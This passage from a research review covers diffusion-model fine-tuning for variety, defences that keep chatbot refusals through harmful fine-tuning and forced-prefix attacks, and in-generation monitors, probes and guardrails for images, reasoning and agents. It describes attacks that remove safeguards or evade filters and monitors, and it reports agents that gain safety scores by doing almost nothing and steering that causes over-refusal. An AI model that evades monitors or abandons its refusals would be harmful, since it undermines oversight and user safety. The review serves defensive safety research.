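The last column is the total variation distance between the two curves. It is an upper bound on how much this shift alone can change the probability of an outcome if the later steps stay the same. By this measure, the penalty is not too small at early steps, because a shift that incurs a small penalty also has little room to change the outcome. But late shifts rarely come near their bound, because the composition is usually settled by then and a shift of the same size mostly alters texture. A uniform KL penalty therefore heavily penalizes changes in detail that hardly affect variety. A developer who raises it enough to protect the composition also prevents the model from improving the details.

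### Penalising only the first steps

DiverseGRPO replaces the KL penalty with half the squared shift, without dividing by the variance, so a shift of 0.1 adds the same penalty, 0.005, at every step the penalty applies to. These are only the first four denoising steps, which made up 40% of the ten steps used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two thirds of the six used to train Flux, another image model.

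The method also adds a bonus for unusual pictures. It groups the pictures generated from the same prompt by appearance, divides the total number of pictures by the size of each group, and gives every picture in the group a bonus equal to the square root of the result. Among 16 pictures, one that is alone in its group gets a bonus of 4, while each member of a group of nine gets 1.33.

Liu and colleagues measured variety with DreamSim, a distance trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. When PickScore, a model of human preferences, supplied the reward, variety was 18.8% higher than with ordinary training for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 13.9% higher for Flux. With a different reward model, the gain for Stable Diffusion was also 13.9%. Scores for picture quality and fit to the prompt rose by 0.1% to 3.4% in all three cases.

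These figures are for the early penalty and the bonus combined. In a separate test, the penalty alone increased variety and the bonus increased it further. But the ordinary training in the main comparison had no penalty, because Liu and colleagues found that a KL term slowed the improvement in quality too much for a direct comparison. Their results therefore show that penalising early steps is better than no penalty, but not that early steps are the right ones to penalise. Extending the penalty to more steps also increased variety a little, but took more computation.

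A second group compared DiverseGRPO with a uniform KL penalty. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, present a method called DRIFT, which rewards each finished picture for differing from others drawn from the same prompt. They tested it against several alternatives with PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Variety, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Reward | Variety, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Reward |
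|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.748 | 0.265 | 0.647 | 0.173 |
| No penalty | 0.380 | 0.593 | 0.376 | 0.735 |
| Uniform KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.550 | 0.401 | 0.741 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 0.653 | 0.440 | 0.859 |
| GARDO | 0.457 | 0.618 | 0.444 | 0.854 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.919 | 0.469 | 0.913 |

DiverseGRPO and GARDO both beat the uniform penalty on variety and reward, with similar results. GARDO applies its penalty selectively and gives more weight to varied pictures. Both methods reward variety directly, which could account for much of their advantage. DRIFT did best, although its variety score benefits from having DreamSim in its training reward. It also beat the other trained models in these two settings on three other measures of variety, sometimes only slightly. DRIFT also treats steps differently, since the noise it adds to the prompt during training is strongest at the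 beginning.

### Whether to train the early steps at all

Changes to a high-leverage step will matter, but a developer still has to decide whether to encourage or prevent them. Some developers of image models have updated only the late steps, partly because a grade for the finished picture seems more informative about those steps. Leaving the early steps alone might also preserve variety.

Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, argue that the early steps need training too, because a small change there passes through all the remaining steps and can alter the picture more than a late change. They also argue that updating fewer steps makes the model less likely to turn many different starting noises into similar pictures. Their method therefore begins by training 5 of the 20 denoising steps and gradually extends to all of them. While generating pictures for training, it also abandons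 unpromising partial pictures and makes several continuations of promising ones.

A separate experiment compared choices of steps using the Inception Score, which rises when pictures are both recognisable and varied. At similar rewards, training five steps drawn from anywhere in the trajectory gave a higher score than training all 20. With branching added, five steps from anywhere also scored higher than five late ones. This supports spreading a limited number of updates over the trajectory, but it does not show that training only early steps would be best, because the higher-scoring steps came from the whole trajectory.

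The complete method compared well with newer alternatives. On prompts about animals doing unusual things, it scored 0.383 for matching the prompt, slightly below the 0.389 of DanceGRPO, a recent method that grades pictures in groups. However, its pictures for the same prompt varied more (0.769 against 0.762). Combining the two methods raised the score for matching the prompt to 0.413 and the score for variety to 0.778.

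Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, draw a different conclusion from the same coarse-to-fine process. They argue that the early picture is too noisy for the final grade to say which changes were good. Their method detects three stages from the amount of noise and from how quickly the predicted picture comes to match the prompt, and gives each stage its own reward:

- Early on, the model earns a reward for moving away from the starting noise.
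- In the middle, it earns the human-preference reward plus a bonus for exploration.
- Near the end, it pays a penalty for departing from the original model's picture.

Yan and colleagues used several methods to train models to roughly the same aesthetic score, then compared how varied the models' pictures were. Their own three-stage method scored 0.653 for variety, against 0.601 for DDPO, a standard method that trains all steps on the final reward. B²-DiffuRL, which concentrates on late steps, scored 0.647, so it achieved most of the gain over DDPO without the three-stage design.

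They also removed parts of the method, and recorded the Inception Score and the hours of training needed to reach a set reward:

| Version | Inception Score | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.91 | 10.41 |
| A fixed exploration reward in every stage | 22.59 | 8.02 |
| Middle-stage reward only | 22.61 | 8.95 |
| Early and middle rewards | 23.49 | 6.81 |
| All three | 23.92 | 6.59 |

Restricting the special reward to the middle stage gave almost the same score as exploring at every stage, and took longer. Giving the early steps their own reward as well produced a larger improvement. This narrows the disagreement with Neupane and colleagues. Both methods do better by training the early steps, but one rewards those steps using the final grade and the other uses a simpler target. A direct test would be to train the same model with each reward at the early steps, keeping everything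 else unchanged.

### Constraining the pictures instead of the path

A penalty at any denoising step controls variety only indirectly, because a model can change its path without changing the mix of pictures it produces. Suppose a deterministic model turns noise A into a cat and noise B into a dog, and training swaps the two. The model still draws cats and dogs equally often, but a penalty on the path would be large. In general, the KL divergence between two sets of whole trajectories equals the divergence between their finished outputs plus a term for differences in how the model reached them, and the path penalty includes both.

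Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, add a term that depends only on the finished pictures. In one version, each picture's reward goes up by its average distance from the trained model's other pictures and down by its average distance from the original model's pictures. If those averages are 0.8 and 0.6, the reward rises by 0.2 before weighting. If the picture nearly copies the trained model's other pictures, so that the averages are 0.1 and 0.6, the reward falls by 0.5.

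They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on prompts that specify objects, colours and positions, and compared models once each had reached 96% on that task. With the path penalty alone, variety was 0.174. The three versions of the new term raised it to between 0.193 and 0.225 and kept the pictures closer to the original model's. A stronger path penalty couldn't match this, because models trained with it never reached 96%. Each result is an average of three training runs. The extra calculations made each training step take 3% to 9% longer, and some versions also needed more steps to reach the target.

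Even the best version's variety remained well below the original model's 0.302. Passaro and colleagues also kept the path penalty to stabilise training, so their result supports adding a constraint on outputs but not removing that penalty. DRIFT's reward for variety is nearly the same as one of their three versions, and it also outperformed a path penalty. For a property of the whole collection of pictures, such as variety, measuring it directly seems to work better than guessing which steps protect it.

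### Protecting the tokens that carry a refusal

Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot on new data, and this can remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions paired with harmful answers. After six updates, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The predictions for the first few tokens changed most, as we would expect if safety training had mainly affected the opening of a reply.

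They responded with a training rule that resists change at the first five tokens. The rule multiplies the usual update for each training token by

2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the original chatbot, and β sets the strength of protection. They used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Suppose training has already made a token ten times as likely as it was. The next update then has 48% of its normal strength at the first position, 2% at the second to fifth, and 89% after that. The model can learn new content freely but finds it hard to learn a new way of opening its replies.

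In the attack with 100 harmful examples, 88.9% of the Llama model's replies were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.6% after protected fine-tuning. For a Gemma chatbot, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. The protection also helped when the training data was harmless. After training on dialogue summaries, the Llama model gave harmful replies 23.4% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2% with protected fine-tuning. The protection usually reduced ability only slightly, but it lowered the Llama model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%.

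*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method that protects certain words during fine-tuning. It selects words to which a safety-trained model gives more probability than its base model does when answering harmful questions. The top 50 include "cannot" but also "I", "or" and a comma. A KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's relative preferences among these 50 close to the original chatbot's at every position in the answer.

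Raising the scores of all 50 words in a base model reduced its rate of harmful replies from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random words had almost no effect. Banning the 50 words instead increased the rate only to 41.5%, so the model could often avoid a harmful answer without them.

PACT and Qi and colleagues' rule faced the same test, in which 500 of 5,000 training examples were harmful. These are results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent, with harmful replies measured on HarmBench:

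| Fine-tuning method | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful replies | News-sorting accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 7.0 | 83.2 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 94.5 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| First five tokens protected | 56.0 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 45.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 | 29.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |

Protecting the first five tokens worked much less well here than in Qi and colleagues' experiments, and on mathematics it cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning. This test used more harmful examples and newer models, and either change could have contributed to the weaker result. PACT led to far fewer harmful replies on both tasks. It also kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics, and its news-sorting accuracy was about the same as with the first five tokens protected. But after the mathematics training, the model trained with PACT still gave harmful replies four times as often as before.

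PACT's success on the news task seems to come more from a change involving the reference model than from the choice of words, which the paper's name emphasizes. With a penalty on the whole vocabulary, 73.0% of replies were harmful. Restricting the penalty to the 50 words lowered this to 69.0%, and giving the most important words more weight lowered it to 51.5%. The change involving the reference model then lowered it to 10.5%.

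This change addresses a problem that shallow alignment creates. The penalty compares the model in training with the original chatbot, and both are given the training answer so far. If that answer is harmful, the original chatbot also predicts that it will continue, so it is no longer a good example of refusal. PACT therefore mixes in predictions the chatbot makes without the user's question. The mixing is strongest early in the answer and then fades. The rate on HarmBench was 13.5% with the fading and 10.5% without it, although the fading helped slightly on another benchmark. So PACT benefits from choosing which words to penalize, but far more from comparing the model with a better reference.

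### Teaching recovery later in the reply

Protecting the first few tokens preserves a refusal that depends on them. It can't help when someone forces the model to begin with a harmful answer, because the refusal never starts. For this case, Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse after a harmful answer had begun.

The training data included 256 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of these examples, the model had to refuse from the start. In the other half, the response began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model had to continue with the refusal. The training data also included the model's own earlier answers to harmless requests, to preserve its other behaviour.

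The effects on Llama-2-7B-Chat were large:

| Attack | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the question | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two attacks closely resemble the training examples, so the smaller improvement against optimised text is a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks. The retrained model still lost its refusals when an attacker fine-tuned it on harmful data, though often less completely. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That small drop is weak evidence about over-refusal, because a model can answer ordinary requests well and still refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous.

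In diffusion language models, the same idea can work at any position, and Jeung and colleagues' A2D nearly eliminated harmful completions this way. Xie and colleagues instead used their finding about middle tokens to train models to refuse in the middle of the reply. Their test did not separate the effect of position from that of wording, so it is weaker evidence for favouring the middle than A2D's results are for training at every position.

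The two remedies for left-to-right chatbots can work together because they protect against different events. The first helps refusals survive when customers fine-tune the model, and the second helps the model recover when a user writes a bad start to its reply. The second remedy also changes where the model commits. Before recovery training, five harmful tokens often settled the outcome, but afterwards the model could still refuse 40 tokens later. A developer who protects only the steps that were decisive before retraining may therefore be protecting the wrong ones afterwards.

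### Separating position, entropy and leverage

Treating steps differently helped in all three areas, but the evidence for why it helped differs. For images, the position of the trained steps matters at least in part, since training steps from across the trajectory gave more variety than training only late ones. For reasoning, selecting steps by entropy helped larger models, but the benefit may come from continued exploration. For refusals, protecting the first five tokens worked well on two older chatbots but poorly on a newer model, where most of PACT's gain came from a better reference.

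Almost none of these methods select steps by measuring how much each one changes the outcome. Phi-4's training on "pivotal tokens" comes closest, and DiverseGRPO is based on a coarser version, a measurement of shared denoising steps. One reason is the amount of computation required. The 32-billion-parameter model in the entropy experiments produced answers averaging about 5,800 tokens. Rerunning one such answer 100 times from each of 20 points would take about 5.8 million tokens, 1,000 times as many as the answer itself. Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of answers, so developers can't do this for each one.

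Researchers could measure leverage for a small sample of tokens and use the results to train a predictor that takes little compute. A fair test would train the same model four times, using the 20% of tokens with the highest predicted leverage, the 20% with the highest entropy, a random 20%, and all of them. If the random tokens worked as well as the high-entropy ones, the gain would come from updating fewer tokens. If the high-leverage tokens did best, measuring leverage might be worth the compute. For images, a similar experiment would apply a penalty of the same total strength to the early, middle or late steps, with no bonus for variety.

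## Monitoring and steering before the output is finished: what tests show

Training makes unsafe outputs less likely, but some will still occur. Developers can also monitor each output while the model generates it, and stop or correct it partway. For an image generator or a chatbot, this saves the computation needed to finish an output that the provider would discard. For an agent, it can prevent the harm itself, because an agent's actions take effect before the run ends. But an early check has less of the output to examine than a late one, and may add little to what the prompt already shows.

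### Reading a picture that is still mostly noise

The noise that an image generator predicts at each denoising step also gives a preview of the finished picture. If z is the noisy state, n the predicted noise, and a the share of the variance that comes from the picture, the preview is

(z − √(1 − a)·n) / √a

The preview formula multiplies any error in the predicted noise by √((1 − a)/a), where a is the share of the variance that comes from the picture. This factor is 1 when a is 50% and about 10 when a is 1%, so early previews are unreliable. A detector can use the preview, the predicted noise, or other features inside the network.

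Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, introduced In-Generation Detection, which feeds the predicted noise to a small classifier. They trained it on 1,400 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts for violent, sexual and other unsafe pictures, and 1,400 ordinary captions. They then tested it on 647 new prompts of each kind, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps:

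| Step at which the classifier reads the noise | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 0.955 |
| 10 | 84.5% | 0.921 |
| 15 | 80.8% | 0.883 |
| 25 | 84.0% | 0.917 |
| 35 | 87.6% | 0.946 |
| 50 | 90.3% | 0.962 |

Checking at step 5 therefore barely reduces accuracy. This is suspicious, because the picture has hardly begun to form by then, and accuracy falls and then rises again.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) presents Wukong, a detector that uses the generator's internal features at step 10. It compares regions of the unfinished image with seven concepts, such as violence and self-harm, using associations between words and image regions that the generator has already learned. Its AUROC was 0.955 on a new test set and 0.877 on I2P. On every test set, AUROC was already above 0.7 at the first step and peaked within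 the first ten steps.

Wukong returned a result in about 1.9 seconds, while finishing a picture and then filtering it typically took over 10 seconds. Wukong saves that time only on pictures it stops, and it adds 0.12 seconds to each of the others. The timings for the separate parts imply that a full 50-step picture takes about 7.9 seconds without a filter. If Wukong is an extra check, it therefore has to stop about 2% of requests before it saves any time overall. If it replaces a filter on finished pictures, it also saves that filter's time.

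Both detectors depend on features of a particular generator, although each performed about equally well on three versions of Stable Diffusion. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that is easier to move between generators. It turns the partly denoised state into a rough picture, blurs away some of the noise, and passes the result to a classifier that all generators share. Each generator needs its own converter, but fitting one takes as few as 100 examples and no safety labels.

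F1 measures FlowGuard's accuracy by combining the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe pictures it catches (1 is perfect). At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on five generators used in its training and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. On two of those four, it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures. FlowGuard was clearly less accurate when it checked early, with an average F1 of about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested and 0.95 at the end.

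This difference from Wukong and In-Generation Detection may come from the detectors' inputs. The predicted noise and the generator's internal features depend directly on the prompt, whereas FlowGuard's classifier uses only the rough picture, so it can't work until something recognisable appears.

### What the prompt already gives away

In-Generation Detection's test labelled every I2P prompt unsafe and every caption safe, whatever picture resulted. Liu, Zhang and Long labelled the pictures instead, and found that only 32% of those generated from I2P prompts were unsafe. If the same share held in In-Generation Detection's test, a perfect judge of pictures would agree with all of the caption labels but only about a third of the I2P labels, for an accuracy of 66%. In-Generation Detection scored 91%, so in many cases it must have been recognising the kind of prompt. The 32% comes from a different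 version of Stable Diffusion, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Recognising the kind of prompt would also explain why detection worked as well at step 5 as at step 50.

Existing prompt filters did worse on this test. The best, OpenAI's moderation tool, had an AUROC of 0.889. But Yang, Shi and colleagues trained their own classifier on 2,800 prompts and did not train the filters on them. A text classifier trained on the same prompts might have done as well as theirs.

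A prompt check can make an accurate early detector nearly redundant. Suppose a generator would produce 100 unsafe pictures, an early detector catches 90 of them, and a prompt filter catches 80 of those 90. Adding the detector to the filter then stops only 10 more pictures. The filter also saves more computation on the 80 that both would catch, because it acts before the first denoising step.

Monitoring the generation is most useful when one prompt can lead to different outcomes. In one of Wukong's examples, a prompt about fingers on bare flesh produced a harmless close-up of hands with one random seed and a sexual picture with another. No prompt filter can tell them apart. Such cases seem common, since 83% of I2P prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in ten attempts, even though most pictures were safe.

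On I2P, where the labels came from the pictures, Wukong's AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.818 for the best prompt filter. On prompts that attackers had disguised to get past filters, Wukong scored between 0.83 and 0.92, while the best filter for each attack scored between 0.58 and 0.65. These results are better evidence for checking during generation. A stricter test would compare only pictures that came from the same prompt, so that knowing the prompt could not help. Wukong's dataset would make this possible because it has ten pictures for each prompt.

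### Probes on unfinished reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied whether a monitor can use a model's chain of thought to predict whether the model will comply with a harmful request. They cut the reasoning after every sentence, had the model reply from there, and graded each reply as safe or unsafe. They trained a linear probe to predict the grade from the activations at the end of the last sentence before each cut. Other monitors used only the text of the reasoning.

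For s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 for identifying safe replies was 69 to 74 out of 100 on three sets of harmful requests. The best text monitor on each set scored 52 to 65, and guessing scored 24 to 33. Graduate students who did the same task on 60 cases averaged 52 if they had studied labelled examples and 57 if they had not.

The probe also had the highest F1 on the four other models. But on two of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a text classifier matched or beat it on a measure that does not depend on the monitor's alarm threshold. The advantage of reading activations is therefore less consistent than the F1 scores suggest.

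Checking early made the probe much less accurate. Its F1 on s1.1-7B rose almost linearly, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 after all of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable prediction needs about half of the reasoning. Even before any reasoning, though, the probe scored close to the 52 that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, achieved by reading the complete chain.

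Every request in this test was harmful, but the probe could still have learned which ones the model usually refuses. The models had also been fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning without further safety training, so their refusals may have been less settled than an ordinary chatbot's. By comparison, Ri and colleagues' probes already predicted refusal well at the first token of the thinking.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on seven reasoning models, had more mixed results. It compared probes that read one token with probes that pool information from the whole prompt and chain of thought. The single-token probes had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.925 for pooling probes that kept the strongest signal seen so far. Language models that judged the reasoning from its text scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

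The weak single-token result does not necessarily contradict Chan and colleagues, whose probe also read one token at a time, because the 0.72 is an average over several kinds of training data. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the single-token probe on what the models had actually done, it beat the best text judge on five of the seven models. A single token can therefore be informative, but the probe's score fluctuates so much that they do not consider it suitable for tracking a model as it reasons.

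Pooled probes trained only to recognise harmful text did nearly as well as those trained on the models' behaviour, with a difference of under 3 points on five of the seven models. High scores on this benchmark may therefore require little more than spotting harmful content, much of which is already in the prompt. A monitor is most needed when the reasoning looks safe but the reply is harmful. The probes caught only about 40% of these cases when Chrabąszcz and colleagues set the alarm to go off for 5% of safe replies.

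Probes also transferred unreliably to another dataset. Those trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.88 for five models, but 0.31 and 0.46 for two versions of Google's Gemma, which is worse than guessing. Adding a second classifier that used changes in the probe's score over time raised those two figures to 0.93 and 0.91. This classifier was trained on labelled examples from the new collection, so a developer would need such examples from any new setting.

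Early signals also appear for ordinary mistakes. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a probe on the first reasoning step predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.800 for the whole chain, according to *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). The test had only 89 cases, and the probe may have detected which questions were harder.

### Forecasting what an agent's action will lead to

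A monitor can also try to predict the consequences of an agent's next action before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested three arrangements:

- No prediction: the agent acts without outside forecasts.
- Optional advice: the agent can ask a second model what an action would lead to, then do as it likes.
- Blocking: the second model checks each eligible action, and the agent has to revise any action that it predicts will be unsafe.

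In most tests the "second model" was another copy of the agent's own model. The following scores, out of 100, are for office-style digital tasks with rules about tools and data:

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: blocking | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
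| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer in the first test, although two completed noticeably less of their work. The title's warning applies more to the second test, which used simulated household tasks. There, blocking raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini. The share fell slightly for Qwen and GPT, and from 28% to 21% for GLM.

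Optional advice did little to improve safety. The agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of the digital runs and usually changed their planned action afterwards, but at most a fifth of those changes made the action safer. Blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction on the digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

Inaccurate forecasts are part of the problem. The predictors became worse at recognising risks several actions ahead. Their overall accuracy could hide this, because most actions are safe, so a predictor can miss many of the risky ones and still be right most of the time.

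Some of the safety gain also did not depend on the forecasts' content. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues replaced the explanations given to Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by a further 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. An agent can score well on safety by doing almost nothing, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

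They also replaced the forecasts with real results by running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and showing the agent what happened. Qwen scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, and violations still occurred. A correct result for one action shows only what that action does. An agent may safely read a customer file and copy it into a draft, then break a rule by publishing the draft five actions later. To avoid this, it would have to remember what the earlier results implied, which the agents did not always do. In one run, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to proceed without checking anything else.

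Small risks also add up over a run. If each of 40 actions still has an independent 1% chance of a violation after checking, about a third of runs will contain at least one.

Some actions may be easier to predict than their long-term consequences. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) reports that over the course of training, agents become more able to produce their next action from the prompt without reasoning first. A monitor could therefore often predict the next action before the agent writes any reasoning. To predict an action much later in the run, it would still have to predict how the environment will change in the meantime.

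### Correcting the output only when needed

Steering changes an output during generation instead of stopping it. It can work when restricted to certain steps. Sakamoto and Sakamoto steer image generation within a detected band of steps, and another method fixes refusal words early in a diffusion language model's generation. A controller can instead monitor risk throughout generation and adjust the strength of each correction.

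In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) trained such a controller for Stable Diffusion. At every fifth step of the 50-step denoising process, it receives an estimate of how unsafe the finished picture will be and sets a correction strength between 0 and 1. The correction subtracts part of the predicted noise, but only where the user's prompt and an unsafe concept push the picture in the same direction. Training rewarded the controller for reducing risk and for good final pictures, and penalized strong corrections.

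To test whether varying the strength helped, they fixed it at 0.5 and compared the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| | No correction | Fixed strength | Strength set by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case share of unsafe pictures, ordinary prompts | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Worst-case share, disguised prompts | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Distance from real pictures (lower is better) | 14.4 | 17.2 | 15.8 |
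| Match to the prompt (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The worst-case share is an estimate of the largest proportion of unsafe pictures a user would see in a batch of 25 prompts. The controller did better on safety than the fixed strength and damaged picture quality about half as much. However, Han and Lee tried only one fixed strength, and a different one might have come closer to the controller's results. The safety scores also varied a lot. Because the experiment compares variable with constant strength, it does not show whether a few brief corrections would be enough.

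The controller's advantage over other safety methods is less certain. In the main comparison on ordinary prompts, 21% of its pictures were unsafe, the same as for a rival called SAFREE. Han and Lee report 19% for the same method in the fixed-strength test.

A second experiment shows why it can help to keep monitoring during generation. An attacker swapped a harmless prompt for an unsafe one partway through and altered the picture's internal state, so an early check would have covered only the harmless prompt. When the attack came after 15 of the 50 steps, 28% of the controller's pictures were unsafe, compared with 62% for SAFREE and 60% with no correction. When it came after 35 steps, 48% of the controller's pictures were unsafe, probably because the controller had few chances left to respond. The attack requires access to the generator's internals, which users of a commercial service normally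 lack.

The main side effect of steering reasoning models is that they refuse too many harmless requests. Ri and colleagues tested several methods that intervene while a model is thinking. Some had little effect, and those that made the model comply with fewer harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones. Using such a method only when a risk signal appears would prevent some of these unnecessary refusals, but not those caused by false alarms.

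### Cheap checks that call in costly ones

A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on every step, and a more compute-intensive check only on what the first one flags. This puts the most effort where risk appears instead of at positions chosen in advance.

At a threshold that caught 95% of the I2P prompts, the detector in In-Generation Detection also flagged 26% of the ordinary captions. If 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe and these rates hold, the detector flags 95 unsafe requests and about 2,600 safe ones. The more resource-intensive check then runs on about 2,700 requests instead of 10,000. The other 5 unsafe requests never reach that check, so improving it cannot catch them.

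The second check matters even more when the first runs on many steps. If a lightweight first check wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, and its errors are independent, 63% of safe 100-step runs will trigger at least one alarm. Stopping the run at every alarm would make the system nearly unusable, but running the second check on one step in a hundred adds little compute.

Han and Lee's controller has one check that takes a lot of computation and one that takes little, although it does not use them as a cascade. The first turns the preview into a full picture and runs two safety classifiers on it, one of them through an outside service. The second is a small network that they trained to imitate the first check's scores directly from the generator's internal state. The network separated risky states from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.96 and missed 4% of the risky ones. Against an attack designed to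 defeat the whole control system, it missed 17%. In a cascade, an attacker would also have reason to target the small network, since fooling it would keep the other check from running.

*SFCoT* (2026) describes a related design for reasoning text. It scores each thought for wording, meaning and compliance with policy, combines the scores, and halts the reasoning if a thought is clearly unsafe. It also has a grey zone for thoughts between "safe" and "unsafe". A cascade could score the wording of every thought and run the other two checks only on doubtful ones, which would save computation if the wording score rarely missed a dangerous thought.

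Reviewing only some of an agent's actions closely could greatly reduce token use. Blocking used 6.3 times the usual number of tokens in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' digital tasks. If a check that used little compute had passed on only a tenth of the actions for closer review, and the extra tokens had fallen in proportion, the total would have been about 1.5 times the usual number. Optional advice used 2.1 times the usual number, but it relied on the agent to decide when it needed help. An agent that does not notice a risk has no reason to request advice, so the initial check should be separate from the agent. If the agent finds an answer key at action 30, that check can trigger a closer review of action 31, which a monitor that reads only the first ten actions would miss.

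## How to divide a limited oversight budget along a trajectory

Developers can't closely review every step of every output. In one test described earlier, checking an agent's actions before they ran used 6.3 times the usual number of tokens. The argument for concentrating a limited number of checks on a few steps has four premises:

1. A few steps settle most of the outcome.
2. The overseer can find those steps in time to act.
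3. Acting at those steps changes the outcome.
4. Failures will not move to steps that nobody checks.

A few steps often decide the outcome, as when a single name or digit determined an answer from GPT-3.5. But an agent with the same small chance of misbehaving at every action has no such decisive steps, and neither does a solution that is built up over hundreds of small moves.

Finding the steps in time is harder. Reruns take too much computation to use on live outputs, and a token's entropy is a poor guide to its influence. Their position also varies between models. Gemma often settled on its answers much earlier in its reasoning than gpt-oss-20b did. With coding agents, a second model flagged at most 8.7% of failures before the run had committed to an outcome.

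Acting at a few steps can work very well. Guidance at 10 of 250 denoising steps changed the class of almost every picture. Those steps came after the point where such models normally commit to a class, so developers have to test interventions directly instead of assuming that the commitment point is the best place to act.

How to divide the budget depends on whether the checks change where failures occur. If they don't, a developer can measure where failures occur and place the checks accordingly. If they do, those measurements will be out of date as soon as the checks are in place.

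### If failures stay where they are

A model whose weights do not change, and which receives the same mix of requests, will keep failing in roughly the same places. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, separate problems like this, such as quality control and random accidents, from those with an adversary who acts strategically. For fixed failures, each check should go where it prevents the most harm:

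harm prevented = share of failures at that point × share of those that the check catches × harm avoided by stopping one

If some checks cost more than others, we divide by the cost, which includes the cost of false alarms.

Suppose 40% of failures happen early and cause 1 unit of harm each, while 60% happen late and cause 0.5 units each. If a check at either point catches 80% of the failures there, an early check prevents an average of 0.4 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.32 units of harm per failing run, and a late check prevents 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. With only one check per run, that check should always be early. But if early checks catch only 50% of early failures, they prevent 0.20 units, and a late check is always the better choice.

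A second early check in the same run would prevent less than the first, because the first leaves less to catch. After one early check at 80%, another would prevent only 0.064, even if its errors were independent of the first one's. A late check would still prevent 0.24.

Waiting usually makes a failure easier to detect but may leave less harm to prevent. Suppose a check right after an agent's mistake would catch it 30% of the time, and a check ten actions later would catch it 90% of the time. The later check is better if the agent has only edited files that a program can restore, but if it has emailed customers in the meantime, the later check would come too late to stop those emails.

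*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by how far an agent can reverse them. Some change nothing, some can be undone exactly, some can only be compensated for at a penalty, and some are permanent. Once an agent has done something it can't exactly undo, better planning can't remove the penalty, so the paper suggests designing workflows that delay irreversible steps. This would also help an overseer, because it is easier to guard a "send" or "publish" step than to find a turning point somewhere in the reasoning. An irreversible action near the start can be especially damaging because, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes, it limits the corrections available for the rest of the run.

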